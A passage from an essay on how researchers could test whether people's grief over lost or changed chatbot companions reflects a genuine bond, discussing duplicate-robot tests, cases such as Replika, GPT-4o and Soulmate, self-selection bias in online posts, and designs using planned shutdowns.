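| Choice | What a preference for the first option would show |
|---|---|
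| Original with history or duplicate without it | The person prefers the familiar partner, but the machine or the history could be the reason |
| Duplicate with history or original without it | The history matters more than the machine |
| Original with history or duplicate with the same history | The original machine matters in itself |

Only the last result would meet Khan and Blagrove's requirement of selectivity. Suppose Wim's physiotherapist brought him an identical robot with all the old one's data. If he knew which was which and still wanted his own, the robot's abilities and memory could not explain his choice. He might value the original because it was there during his recovery, as people prefer their own wedding ring to a perfect replica.

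Nobody appears to have run the full test. Khan and Blagrove describe the AIBO repairs as an accidental, uncontrolled version of it. The closest experiments they cite compared different kinds of partner, such as a dog and a robotic replica, but the test requires two robots of the same kind.

Chatbot users never see the server, so it makes more sense to vary the history, the underlying model and the persona than to vary the machine. Companies and technical faults have already changed these parts separately, but without giving users a controlled choice.

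| Case | What remained | What was lost | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A36's new phone | The app and login | Memory of past conversations | Grief for a close friend |
| Replika, 2023 | The app and the companion | Erotic role-play | Sadness, anger and requests for refunds |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | The service | GPT-4o | Some users no longer recognised their companion |
| Soulmate, 2023 | Whatever users had saved | The app | Most users rebuilt the persona elsewhere |

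Users evidently disagree about what makes a changed companion still the same one. A36 missed the memories, while Rui's user thought that Rui could not exist without GPT-4o. Many Soulmate users were willing to continue with a different model if it had a similar persona. A study of selectivity in bonds with chatbots would therefore have to ask each person beforehand which part of their partner they consider essential, then offer copies with and without that part.

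New Chinese rules against services that induce emotional dependence took effect on 15 July 2026, and the chatbots Doubao and Qwen ended their companion features that day. Sixth Tone reports that Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, but users doubted that the transferred characters would be the ones they knew. Researchers could compare users who moved their character with users who started a new one in the same app, and ask both groups a few months later whether they still missed the original. Randomly assigning users to the two groups would make this a better test, because people who choose to move a character are probably more attached to begin with.

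### Who speaks about a loss

People who aren't upset when a chatbot changes rarely write about it. Suppose 10,000 people lose a chatbot companion and 100 of them grieve. If half of the grieving users post about it and one in a thousand of the others does, about 60 people will post, and five in six of them will be grieving. A researcher who read the posts would conclude that most users were grieving, even though only 1% were.

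The #Keep4o hashtag drew people who wanted the model back, and the accounts in Wu's collection posted almost ten times each on average, so a committed minority may have written much of the material. Lai also warns that users write such posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief. They had a practical reason to do so, because OpenAI had already restored the model once after a protest. Some grief may also be missing, because people who are ashamed of loving a chatbot may say nothing in public.

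In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reduced the problem by studying all discussion in the relevant communities, whether or not it mentioned a loss. They analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments around 19 disruptions, from 90 days before each one to 14 days after. To account for wider trends, they also tracked communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after disruptions. Several of these increases, including those in grief and suicidal expression, were larger when the disruption removed or severely restricted features people used to maintain the relationship.

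That last finding supports the idea that people were reacting to a broken relationship and not just to an inconvenient update. The average increase is less reliable. Do and colleagues included a change only if it cut off access completely or had already drawn a documented negative reaction. This left out updates that nobody minded, which makes disruptions look more harmful on average than they are. The people posting may also have changed, since a crisis can bring back distressed users who had been silent for months.

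Researchers can avoid self-selection by running experiments in which they end the interaction themselves. In one by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, warning people before ending an immersive interaction with an AI reduced their sense of loss, particularly among those who were more attached. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial also ended for everyone, including people who felt nothing for the AI. But the researchers set up the relationships in both studies, and these may differ from a tie that someone has chosen and kept for years.

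Researchers could use a planned shutdown to study those longer ties. As soon as the company announced it, they could recruit a random sample of users, measure their bond and how much they relied on the app, and contact them all again after the closure. They could do the same with users of a similar app that was staying open. Annoyance at losing a good tool would be a poor explanation for the grief if people with stronger bonds grieved more than others who had relied on the app just as much, and kept missing their companion after finding an equally useful replacement.
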